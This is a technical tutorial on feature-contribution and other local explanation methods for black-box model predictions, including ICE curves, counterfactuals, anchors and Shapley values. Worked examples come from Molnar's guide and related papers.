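# Feature-contribution methods for explaining individual predictions of black-box models

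## Black-box models and the ways of explaining one prediction

A feature-contribution method explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. It gives each input a positive or negative number, also called an attribution, for that input's share of the difference between the prediction and a reference level, usually the model's average prediction. Researchers developed these methods mainly for models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees).

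Methods for explaining black-box predictions treat a trained model as a function that takes a row of values and returns a prediction, such as a price or a probability. Each input variable is a feature, and a single case with all its feature values, such as one apartment or one loan applicant, is an instance. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* uses an imaginary apartment as its example. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for 50 square metres on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. An explanation by contributions might assign +€30,000 to the park, +€10,000 to the floor area, nothing to the second floor and −€50,000 to the cat ban. These add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average. The contributions explain the model's output rather than the housing market, so they would still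 add up to −€10,000 if the apartment were really worth €350,000.

A black-box model is one that a person can use to get predictions from inputs without looking inside it. The term describes how someone treats the model more than what the model is, so an analyst can treat even a three-coefficient regression as a black box.

The chapter on Shapley values is from Molnar's guide *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He announced its third edition in March 2025 in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*. That edition added two introductory chapters, one on what people want from explanations and one that gives an overview of the methods.

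### Why explain one prediction

In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar names three goals: improving the model, justifying the model and its predictions, and discovering insights.

The argument for the first goal is that some models get good results for bad reasons. One image classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Another model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of dying if they also had asthma, although asthma is a known risk factor. Hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively with antibiotics, and the data had no feature for this treatment. Shortcuts like these often leave a model's measured performance intact and may even raise it, so a good test score doesn't rule them out. The asthma case gives only limited support to contribution methods, because the researchers caught the error with a model they could read directly.

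Explaining one prediction helps most with odd cases. A modeller can take the instance with the largest error and check whether it is hard to predict, mislabelled, or a sign that the model is not good enough. Otherwise, Molnar thinks methods that describe the whole model do more to improve it. When he entered a competition to forecast water supply, for example, a ranking of the features put mountain snow first, so he looked for other sources of snow data, and his forecasts improved.

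Justification, by contrast, often concerns a single case. An official who receives an unusually low water forecast may have to issue a drought plan and adjust water allocations, and will want to compare the reasons for the forecast with what hydrologists know. If a machine learning system rejects a person's loan application, that person needs some explanation of the rejection to contest it. Regulators who approve medical devices, however, want evidence that the model works as intended, which mostly concerns the model as a whole.

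The last goal, insight, covers both scientific and business uses. For example, a mobile phone company may have a model that predicts which customers are about to cancel. To decide what to do, the marketing team also needs to know why a customer is likely to leave, since a voucher is a poor way to keep someone who is tired of the company's emails. An explanation of the model must therefore also explain the customer's behavior, and it can do so only to the extent that the model has captured what causes people to leave.

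### Molnar's map of the methods

Molnar's *Methods Overview* first divides methods by when the modeller addresses interpretability. In interpretability by design, the modeller picks a training algorithm that produces only readable models, such as linear regressions, decision trees or lists of if-then rules. In post hoc interpretability, the modeller trains any kind of model and analyses it afterwards.

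Models that are readable by design are readable to different degrees. Molnar would call a model "entirely interpretable" only if it is very simple, such as a regression with a handful of coefficients or a very short decision tree. In a regression with hundreds of features, a reader can still interpret each coefficient but cannot take in the whole model. Other models are readable only one prediction at a time. For example, if an image classifier assigns the most common label among the most similar known images, showing those images explains the prediction completely.

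Post hoc methods are either model-specific or model-agnostic. A model-specific method examines parts of one kind of model, for instance by finding the images that most strongly activate a neuron in a neural network. A model-agnostic method records only how the output changes when the inputs change, so it works on any model. Model-agnostic methods are global if they describe average behaviour over a dataset, or local if they explain an individual prediction. The contribution methods covered here are post hoc, model-agnostic and local, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) classifies LIME and Shapley values the same way.

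The argument for ignoring a model's internals is flexibility. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed separating the explanation from the model in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). A team can then replace its model and keep the same kind of explanation, or keep the model and try another kind. Someone who explains a linear regression by its coefficients needs a new kind of explanation after switching to a rule-based classifier.

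Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), took the opposite view. She argued that explanations of black boxes are often unreliable and can mislead, whereas an inherently interpretable model provides an explanation that is faithful to what it computes. Molnar largely agrees. He regards attributions as another model, or at least a complicated estimate, on top of the model they explain, and he doubts that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. But he adds that an interpretable model may predict less well than a complex one, and that several models can perform about equally while supporting different interpretations, which he calls the Rashomon effect. Rudin's argument seems strongest where an interpretable model of similar accuracy is available and the people in charge are free to use it. Where the black box is already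 in use or belongs to someone else, explaining its predictions may be the only option.

Molnar lists seven local methods:

- Ceteris paribus plots trace the prediction for one instance as a single feature varies and the rest stay put.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves draw that same line for many instances.
- LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the black box near the instance with a simple model that people can read.
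- Anchors are rules naming a few feature values that hold the prediction in place whatever happens to the other features.
- Counterfactual explanations identify changes to the features that would produce a desired prediction.
- Shapley values divide the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory.
- SHAP is a way of computing Shapley values, together with global summaries built from them.

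The attribution methods in this list, LIME, Shapley values and SHAP, present a prediction as a sum of feature effects. Ceteris paribus plots and ICE curves instead show how sensitive the model is to one feature. Molnar places counterfactuals and anchors between these two groups, since each explains a prediction through a subset of the features.

Ceteris paribus plots and counterfactuals show predictions that the model actually makes, so Molnar rates them above attributions for justifying a decision. Attributions have the advantage of covering every feature at once and allowing a choice of comparison group.

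He also warns against treating the map's categories as strict. Logistic regression counts as interpretable by design, yet its user has to transform the coefficients to get odds ratios and compute marginal effects to interpret the model in terms of probabilities. Marginal effects also work on other models, so they look like a post hoc method. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, count as black boxes, but with a maximum depth of one split per tree they come close to a readable additive model. In his last example, multiplying each feature value in a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, which are classed as a model-agnostic method.

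### Sample, intervene, predict, aggregate

Molnar describes all model-agnostic methods as following the same four steps, even though the seven methods look different. His account comes from *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019), which broke a range of techniques down into these steps.

1. Sampling: the analyst draws instances from the data, often only some of them, to save computation.
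2. Intervention: the analyst changes feature values in those instances. The new values may come from elsewhere in the data, or may be values that nobody has observed.
3. Prediction: the model returns an output for each altered instance. This step needs a finished model, which is why model-agnostic methods are always post hoc.
4. Aggregation: the analyst combines the outputs into a number, a curve or a simpler model.

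Molnar's example is permutation feature importance, a global method. The analyst takes a sample, shuffles the values of one feature among the instances, collects the new predictions and compares the model's error before and after the shuffle. A large increase in error means the model relied on that feature.

The same procedure can give a local or a global result, depending on whether the analyst averages the predictions. Suppose an analyst takes a hundred apartments, sets the floor area of each to 30, 40, 50 square metres and so on, and records the predicted price each time. This gives a hundred ICE curves, one per apartment. Averaging the curves gives a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average predicted price varies with floor area.

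LIME fits the scheme less well because it trains a second model. Scholbeck and colleagues count that training as aggregation because it condenses many predictions into one function. This stretches the meaning of "aggregation", but the first three steps apply easily to LIME, which also alters inputs and records the model's outputs.

Most problems arise in the intervention step. If someone changes the floor area of a one-room apartment to 200 square metres, the model will still predict a price, even though such an apartment probably does not exist. Scholbeck and colleagues note that ICE curves and partial dependence have this weakness when features are correlated, because the altered instances fall in regions where the model had no training data. Any contribution method that replaces feature values without considering the other features carries the same risk.

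### Contributions in a linear model

In a linear model nobody needs to intervene, because the contributions follow from the coefficients. The prediction for an instance x with p features is

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

where each β is a fixed coefficient. The product βᵢxᵢ is the effect of feature i. On its own it is a poor measure of what is special about this instance, since every other instance has such an effect too. The contribution is therefore the effect minus the average effect:

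φᵢ = βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ] = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

Here E[Xᵢ] is the average value of the feature. A feature at exactly its average contributes nothing, however large its coefficient.

One example is the model f = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, where both features are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and so average 0. The instance is x1 = 1/2, x2 = 1/3.

| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
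| x1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 × (1/2 − 0) = +1 |
| x2 | −3 | 1/3 | 0 | −3 × (1/3 − 0) = −1 |

The average prediction is 4, and the prediction for this instance is 1 − 1 + 4, also 4. Feature x1 raised the prediction by 1 and x2 lowered it by 1, but the output alone would look the same if neither feature had any effect. The coefficients alone would also be misleading, because x2 has the larger one even though the two features matter equally for this instance.

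That the contributions sum to the gap between the prediction and the average is no accident of these numbers. Adding up φᵢ over all the features gives

(β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ) − (β₁E[X₁] + … + βₚE[Xₚ])

Adding β₀ to both brackets leaves their difference unchanged and turns the first into f(x) and the second into the average prediction. So for every instance of every linear model, the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

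The averages are taken over a set of instances called the reference data. Choosing different reference data can change the contributions, even for the same model and instance. If x1 were uniform on 0 to 1 instead, its average would be 1/2 and its contribution would drop from +1 to 0. The average prediction would rise to 5, and the contributions would sum to −1, which is again the difference between the instance's prediction and the average prediction.

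Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives a real-data example, a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins. For one male Adelie penguin, the model gives a probability of 0.21 of being female, compared with an average of 0.51. With all penguins as reference data, most features lower this probability, while bill length raises it. With only Adelie penguins as reference data, body weight is the main reason for the low probability. Neither explanation is wrong, because they compare the same prediction with different groups. Readers therefore need to know the reference group to interpret a list of contributions.

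A black box has no coefficients to multiply, but for a model like the one above, changing the inputs and comparing predictions gives the same numbers. If x2 is held at 1/3 while x1 ranges over its interval, the predictions average 3. The actual prediction is 4, and the difference is the +1 from the table. If x1 is held at 1/2 while x2 ranges over its interval, the average is 5 and the difference is −1. This calculation uses only predictions, and it works because the model is additive, meaning that each feature adds its own term whatever the values of the others.

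Many models are not additive. Their features interact, so the joint effect of several features is not the sum of their separate effects. One example is the model "x1 or x2", where each feature is 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1 if at least one feature is 1. When x2 is 0, changing x1 from 0 to 1 changes the prediction from 0 to 1, but when x2 is 1, the same change has no effect. No single coefficient for x1 can therefore be correct in both cases. When both features are 1, either alone would have been enough for the prediction, so dividing the credit between them requires a rule that the model does not contain.

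## Explanations that do not divide up the prediction

Four of the local methods in Molnar's guide do not assign contributions to features, so they need no rule for dividing credit. These methods are ceteris paribus curves, ICE curves, counterfactual explanations and anchors.

### Ceteris paribus curves

"Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things equal". For feature j of an instance x, the curve is the function

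h(z) = f(x with xⱼ replaced by z)

Molnar gives the procedure for a numerical feature in *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a chapter of his guide:

1. The analyst sets up a grid of evenly spaced values for the feature, usually from its minimum to its maximum in the data.
2. For each grid value, the analyst copies the instance, overwrites that one feature and asks the model for a prediction.
3. The analyst plots the predictions as a line and marks the original instance on it with a dot.

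For a categorical feature, the analyst tries every category and draws bars instead of a line. A finer grid gives a smoother curve but needs more calls to the model.

One of Molnar's examples is a male Adelie penguin with a bill 20.6 millimetres deep. As the bill gets shallower, the random forest's probability that the penguin is female rises slightly and then falls steeply. A contribution for bill depth would be a single number, so it could not show this reversal.

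Plotting the curves for several features on a shared scale also lets readers roughly compare the features' effects. Molnar plots the bicycle rentals that a support vector machine, another black-box model, predicts for a winter day with good weather. Changing the number of rentals two days earlier moves the prediction most. A higher temperature would raise the prediction, and a non-working day would lower it. He also compares the temperature curves of different models. The linear model's curve is a straight line, the decision tree's has a single jump, and the random forest's rises smoothly and then flattens.

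*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, an online chapter by Przemyslaw Biecek, gives an example with a categorical feature, class. A random forest gives Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the Titanic, a 0.246 probability of survival. If only his class changes, the probability becomes 0.054 in second class, 0.100 in third class and 0.454 as deck crew. According to the chapter, such figures describe the model's behaviour, not what would happen in reality. Similarly, a model of lung cancer survival can show how its output changes with the treatment entered, but predicting how the patient would fare takes a causal model. The deck crew figure also keeps Henry's passenger fare of 25, the kind of unrealistic combination that arises when features are correlated.

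Because the curves vary one feature at a time, they can miss joint effects completely. Suppose the model is "x1 or x2" and both features are 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the prediction at 1, so both curves are flat, which suggests that neither feature matters. Yet setting both to 0 changes the prediction to 0.

### ICE curves and partial dependence

An ICE plot shows whether a feature affects many instances in the same way. The average of its curves, the partial dependence plot, has at the value z the height

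PD(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(z, the other features of instance i)

where the sum runs over the N instances. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE plots because this average can hide what happens to individual instances. They simulated 1,000 observations from

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X3 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and all three features are uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of X2 is −5 when X3 is negative and −5 + 10 = +5 when it is not. Each case occurs half the time, so the slopes average to zero. Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on these data, and the partial dependence plot for X2 suggested no meaningful relationship. The ICE plot showed one group of lines rising and another falling.

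The same thing happened with real data. In a random forest that predicts median home prices in Boston census tracts, the average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. But for some tracts, the predicted price rose with age. Goldstein and colleagues coloured each tract's line by its average number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with more rooms than the median and to fall in the others.

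They made these differences easier to see by subtracting each curve's value at a common starting point, so that all the curves begin at zero. They also plotted the slopes of the curves. If a feature has no interactions in the model, every instance has the same slope at a given value of the feature, so the slope plot shows a single line. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's guide, calls the slope plot slow to compute and rather impractical.

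For "x1 or x2", the ICE curve for x1 rises from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0 and stays at 1 when x2 is 1. If the two values of x2 are equally common, the partial dependence curve rises from 1/2 to 1, which matches no single instance's ICE curve.

An ICE plot can reveal an interaction without identifying the other feature involved, which is why Goldstein and colleagues needed the colours. With many instances, the lines also become too crowded to read, and their average is hard to judge by eye. The documentation for the software library scikit-learn, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, recommends plotting the average, which is the partial dependence, alongside the ICE lines.

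### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the instance that would produce a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have offered it at £45,000. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) say that counterfactual explanations answer a "why not" question, whereas methods that identify the key factors behind a decision answer a "why" question.

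People can use the same counterfactual in different ways. Interpretable Machine Learning, a set of LMU Munich lecture slides with the same title as Molnar's guide, gives the example of an applicant who would have received credit if she had been a year older and had asked for a larger amount, $12,000. She might apply again next year or object to age discrimination. A developer might suspect a bug, since asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances.

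Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Dandl and Molnar, in the counterfactuals chapter of an earlier edition of the guide, give the quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimise:

L = λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the instance, x′ is the altered version and y′ is the wanted output. The first term is small when the model's output for x′ is close to the target, and the second is small when x′ is close to x. The distance is

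d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

where MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between a value of feature j and that feature's own median. Dividing by it puts pounds, years and square metres on a common scale. The weight λ sets how much hitting the target matters compared with staying close to the instance. Wachter and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance for the output and increasing λ until the search finds a solution within it.

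Suppose the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for the loan amount. Raising the income from £30,000 to £45,000 is then a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5. If borrowing £6,000 less would also lead to approval, that change is a distance of 6,000/4,000 = 1.5 as well. If both changes bring the output equally close to the target, they score equally under the formula.

Most cases have several counterfactuals because the search fixes only the output, and many combinations of feature values may produce it. For example, one counterfactual may change feature A but not B, and another may change B but not A. Which combination is closest also depends on how distance is measured. Dandl and Molnar call the existence of multiple counterfactuals the Rashomon effect, a name Molnar also uses for different models that perform equally well.

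Dandl and Molnar give a real-data example, in which a support vector machine estimates the probability that a customer is a good credit risk. For a 58-year-old unskilled woman who wants to borrow 6,143 over 48 months to buy a car, the model gives 24.2%. A search for changes that would raise this above 50% returned ten counterfactuals, including these four:

| Job | Sex | Age | Duration | Features changed | New probability |
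|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skilled | unchanged | unchanged | 20 months shorter | 2 | 50.1% |
| skilled | unchanged | 6 years younger | 24 months shorter | 3 | 50.5% |
| unchanged | male | 3 years younger | 24 months shorter | 3 | 50.1% |
| skilled | male | 30 years younger | 24 months shorter | 4 | 59.0% |

All ten counterfactuals shorten the loan by 20 to 25 months, and four change the customer's sex. Dandl and Molnar take the changes of sex as a sign that the model is biased. This evidence is only suggestive, because those four also change her age and the loan's duration. A ceteris paribus plot for sex would test its effect directly for this customer.

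The formula above does not favour changing few features, because changing ten features by one scaled unit each adds the same penalty as changing one feature by ten. It also does not penalise unlikely combinations of feature values. In the search that produced the table, Dandl and her co-authors therefore minimise four quantities at once: the gap between the output and the target, the distance to the instance, the number of changed features and the distance to the nearest real data point. Their genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and mutates candidates and keeps the best. It returns a set of trade-offs in which no candidate is better than another on all four quantities.

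Even a likely counterfactual may be of no use to the person who receives it. Dandl and Molnar imagine Anna, whose model predicts that her apartment will rent for €900 a month. She could charge over €1,000 if it were 15 square metres larger, but she cannot enlarge it. When she varies only the features she controls, she finds that allowing pets and installing better-insulated windows would bring the rent to €1,000.

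Researchers are still working on how to find good counterfactuals and what they can guarantee about them. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews how difficult they are to compute. Finding the closest counterfactual is computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most single models, though not for single decision trees. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, even getting close to the best solution is hard. Most existing methods are heuristics, so they can return a change that works but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest. The paper also describes searches for counterfactuals that would still work if the model changed in plausible ways. This matters to a refused applicant, because the lender may have retrained its model before the applicant reapplies.

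Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which guarantees a different outcome only if every other feature keeps its current value. A stronger type would guarantee a different outcome whatever values the other features take, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide one. For example, suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two features, x1 and x2, is 1. If both are 0, the prediction is 0. Setting x1 to 1 changes the prediction only while x2 stays at 0. Setting both to 1 gives 0 again, so no set of new values always changes the prediction.

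Much of the other recent work concerns plausibility. *FCx* (2026) presents another algorithm for finding feasible counterfactuals. *Discovering Sparse Counterfactual Factors via Latent Adjustment for Survey-based Community Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that accounting for dependencies between features makes the suggested changes more plausible and coherent.

In "x1 or x2", an instance with both features at 0 has two equally close counterfactuals, since changing either feature gives 1. With both at 1, both must change to reach 0, so the counterfactual shows the joint effect that the ceteris paribus curves missed, but it does not rank the two features. More generally, a counterfactual does not show how much any feature mattered to the original prediction, whether or not it changes that feature.

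### Anchors

An anchor is a rule about some of the instance's feature values that nearly always fixes the prediction, whatever the other values are. Goerke and Lang's chapter on anchors in an earlier edition of the guide gives the example of a 20-year-old woman in first class on the Titanic, whom a model predicts will survive. The anchor is "if sex is female and class is first, then predict survival", with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 15%.

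*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method and defined both measures. Each measure depends on a procedure for generating altered versions of the instance, such as replacing some of its values with values from other rows of data.

- Precision is the share of altered instances satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction as the original.
- Coverage is the share of all altered instances that satisfy the rule.

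The Titanic rule therefore applies to 15% of the altered passengers, and the model predicts survival for 97% of those. Adding conditions to a rule tends to raise its precision but never increases its coverage. A rule that fixes every feature has perfect precision but applies to almost nothing beyond the original instance. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which they set at 95%.

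Since nobody can check every possible rule on every possible input, the algorithm builds rules step by step and tests them on samples:

1. It starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and creates one candidate for each feature value of the instance.
2. For each candidate, it generates altered instances that satisfy the rule and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same.
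3. It draws further samples mainly where they help to separate the best candidates from their closest rivals. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler working out which slot machine pays best in as few pulls as possible.
4. It keeps the best few candidates, ten in the original experiments, and extends each by one more feature value.
5. It accepts a rule as an anchor only when the samples show with high confidence that its precision is above the threshold. Of the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

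Keeping several candidates protects the search against a poor early choice. On data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or below. An anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use these rules to predict a model's behaviour. The 26 participants, students with some training in machine learning, could answer "I don't know". On income data, after one explanation, participants answered only 43.1% of the cases with anchors but were right in all of those, while with LIME they answered 89.2% and were right in 68.3% of those. After two explanations, they were right in 87.4% of the cases they answered with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. Anchors did better in most of the other comparisons, and participants answered faster with them.

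Anchors are least informative for borderline predictions. For one man whose probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation, race and marital status. Such a rule shows that the prediction is fragile but little else. Goerke and Lang note that unbalanced classes in the sampling data can also distort the result. If a model predicts "healthy" for 96% of the altered patient records, a rule with no conditions already passes a 95% threshold and explains nothing about why a patient was predicted healthy.

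The 95% threshold also allows exceptions. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) instead builds rules that must agree with the model's predictions on past data, and applies them to credit risk. Artelt and colleagues discuss an even stricter kind of rule, the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are.

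For the model "x1 or x2" with both features equal to 1, the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 100% and, if all four combinations are equally likely, a coverage of 50%. The rule "x2 = 1" has the same precision and coverage. An anchor that includes only x1 is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that x2 made no difference. The reader also can't tell from the anchor what would change the prediction.

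### Raw predictions beside contributions

In *Methods Overview*, Molnar prefers to justify decisions with ceteris paribus curves and counterfactuals because they show raw predictions. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values once. Dandl and Molnar add that this needs access only to the prediction function, for instance through a web service, so a company can keep its model and data private.

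This makes counterfactuals easier to verify than contributions, but whoever provides them can still choose which ones to show. In the credit example, the bank could have all ten counterfactuals for the woman and send her only one that changes her job and the length of the loan. The model would really make the stated prediction for that change, but she would never learn that other counterfactuals changed her sex. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several diverse counterfactuals, which reduces this problem, though the bank would still choose which to include.

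In *Shapley Values*, Molnar advises showing ceteris paribus or ICE plots, which display raw predictions, alongside Shapley values rather than in place of them. Shapley values do not show how much an applicant's credit score would rise with another €300 of income a year, but a ceteris paribus curve for income does. Contributions divide the difference between a prediction and the average among the features, which the curves do not do. For example, when both features of "x1 or x2" are 1 and all four combinations are equally likely, the prediction is 1/4 above the average of 3/4. The curves for x1 and x2 are both flat at that point, so they assign none of the difference to either feature.

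## Štrumbelj and Kononenko's contributions over all subsets of features

A simple way to measure what a feature contributes is to hide its value and see how far the prediction moves. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, of the University of Ljubljana, built a method on this idea in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the analyst hides a value by averaging over the alternatives. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes the procedure under the name EXPLAIN. For a categorical feature, the analyst enters each possible value in turn, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions, giving common values more weight. For a numerical feature, the analyst cuts the range into intervals and enters their midpoints. The contribution of feature i is then

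φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(x with xᵢ replaced by a random value Xᵢ)]

On a ceteris paribus plot, this is the height of the curve at the instance minus the curve's average height. In a linear model it equals βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), the same contribution that the coefficients give.

The method fails on "x1 or x2" when both features are 1 and all four combinations are equally likely. Both ceteris paribus curves are flat at that point, so each feature gets a contribution of 1 − 1 = 0, although the prediction is 1/4 above the average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, compare this to asking someone to evaluate "1 or 1" with one of the numbers covered up. The answer is still 1, so the covered number seems irrelevant, whichever one it is.

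In other models the contributions are too large. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a model with four binary features that predicts class 1 when an odd number of the first three are 1, and ignores the fourth. For the instance 1, 0, 1, 1, the model gives class 0 a probability of 1. Hiding any one of the first three features lowers the probability to 1/2, so each of them gets a contribution of 1/2, and the fourth gets 0. These contributions identify the right features, but they sum to 3/2, although the prediction is only 1/2 above the average.

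### Averaging over every subset

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, concluded from the "or" example that the analyst has to vary features together as well as singly. Their method starts from coalitions, a term from game theory for groups of cooperating players. In this setting a coalition is a set of features whose values the analyst treats as known while averaging over all the others. For a coalition Q, the expected prediction is

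f_Q(x) = E[f(X), given that Xᵢ = xᵢ for every i in Q]

If Q is empty, this is the average prediction, and if Q contains every feature, it is the actual prediction for x. Subtracting the average prediction gives the change that comes from knowing the values in Q:

Δ(Q) = f_Q(x) − f_∅(x)

Δ is the value function, the rule that says what each coalition is worth. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so Δ consists of 2ⁿ numbers, whereas an explanation should have only n. Štrumbelj and Kononenko get from one to the other through interactions. They assume that the worth of a coalition is the sum of the interactions among all the groups of features inside it, where a "group" may be a single feature:

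Δ(Q) = Σ I(W), summed over all subsets W of Q

This fixes every interaction by subtraction, starting from the smallest groups. For a single feature, I({i}) = Δ({i}). For a pair, I({i, j}) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}), which is whatever the pair adds beyond its two members. In general,

I(Q) = Δ(Q) − Σ I(W), summed over all subsets W of Q other than Q itself

The last step divides each interaction equally among the features that take part in it:

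φᵢ = Σ I(W) / |W|, summed over all groups W that contain i

where |W| is the number of features in W. In the 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify the equal split by pointing out that the interaction would not exist if any one of its features were missing, so all of them are equally responsible for it.

For "x1 or x2" with both features at 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Known features | Expected prediction | Δ | Interaction |
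|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4 |

Either feature alone is enough to make the prediction certain. Together they add no more than one of them does, so their interaction is −1/4. Each feature's contribution is its individual effect of 1/4 plus half of the interaction, which gives 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The two contributions sum to 1/4, the difference between the prediction and the average.

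The other instances of the same model show how the two methods differ.

| x1, x2 | Prediction minus average | Hiding one feature at a time | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +1/4 | 0 and 0 | +1/8 and +1/8 |
| 1, 0 | +1/4 | +1/2 and 0 | +3/8 and −1/8 |
| 0, 0 | −3/4 | −1/2 and −1/2 | −3/8 and −3/8 |

Only the contributions over all subsets add up to the prediction minus the average. In the middle row, x2 contributes −1/8 even though it makes no difference once x1 is 1. The −1/8 comes from the coalition in which x2 is the only known feature, where knowing that x2 is 0 lowers the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1/2.

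### The same numbers as the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together, given what every smaller group could have earned. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's contributions turn out to follow this rule, with the features as players and Δ as the earnings:

φᵢ = Σ [ |Q|! × (n − |Q| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Δ(Q with i added) − Δ(Q) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions Q that do not contain i. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in the expected prediction from adding feature i to Q.

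The weight on each subset Q is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in Q come before feature i. There are n! possible orders, and |Q|! × (n − |Q| − 1)! of them meet this condition, because the features before i can be in any order among themselves, and so can those after it. The formula therefore gives the average change in the expected prediction when feature i is added to the features before it, over all orders. Molnar, in *Shapley Values*, describes this as feature values entering a room in random order.

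This picture also explains why the formula agrees with the equal split of interactions. The interaction among a group of features enters the total only when the last member joins, and that feature is credited with all of it. Over all the orders, each member is last equally often, so on average each gets an equal share. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved the agreement algebraically in 2010 by collecting every term in which a given Δ appears and summing the coefficients.

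With two features, both weights are 1/2. When both features in the "or" model are 1, x1 changes the prediction by 1/4 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so the average is again 1/8. In Robnik-Šikonja's example with an odd number of 1s, knowing one or two of the three relevant features does not change the probability, and knowing all three raises it by 1/2. The only interaction is therefore among all three, and each feature gets a third of 1/2, or 1/6.

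### One order instead of all of them

An alternative that takes less computation adds the features in a single order. *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) presented one such method, breakDown, as a package for the statistical language R. In the "or" example, if x1 joins first, the expected prediction rises from 3/4 to 1, so x1 gets 1/4. Adding x2 then changes nothing, so x2 gets 0. In the reverse order, x2 gets 1/4 and x1 gets 0.

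Staniak and Biecek pick the order with a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. One version starts from the average prediction and at each step fixes the feature that brings the expected prediction closest to the actual one. The other starts from the actual prediction and at each step averages out the feature that moves it furthest away. Neither version helps with "x1 or x2", because the two features tie at the first step. Which of them gets the credit then depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns in the data.

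For additive models, the order in which features are considered doesn't matter, so breakDown gives the same numbers as the Shapley value. For other models, the results can differ a little or a lot. Staniak and Biecek compared the two methods on a support vector machine that rates Portuguese red wines. The model gave one wine a score of 5.03, against an average of 5.61. Both methods attributed most of the difference to alcohol, with −0.32 from breakDown and −0.31 from the Shapley value. For sulphates, breakDown gave −0.07 and the Shapley value gave −0.19. For fixed acidity, the signs differed, with +0.02 from breakDown and −0.06 from the Shapley value.

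Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, found a much larger disagreement in a random forest trained on Titanic passengers. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of survival. The table shows the contributions in percentage points for two orders, and the Shapley values.

| Order of joining | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
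| sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |
| Shapley value, all orders | −9 | +24 | +41 |

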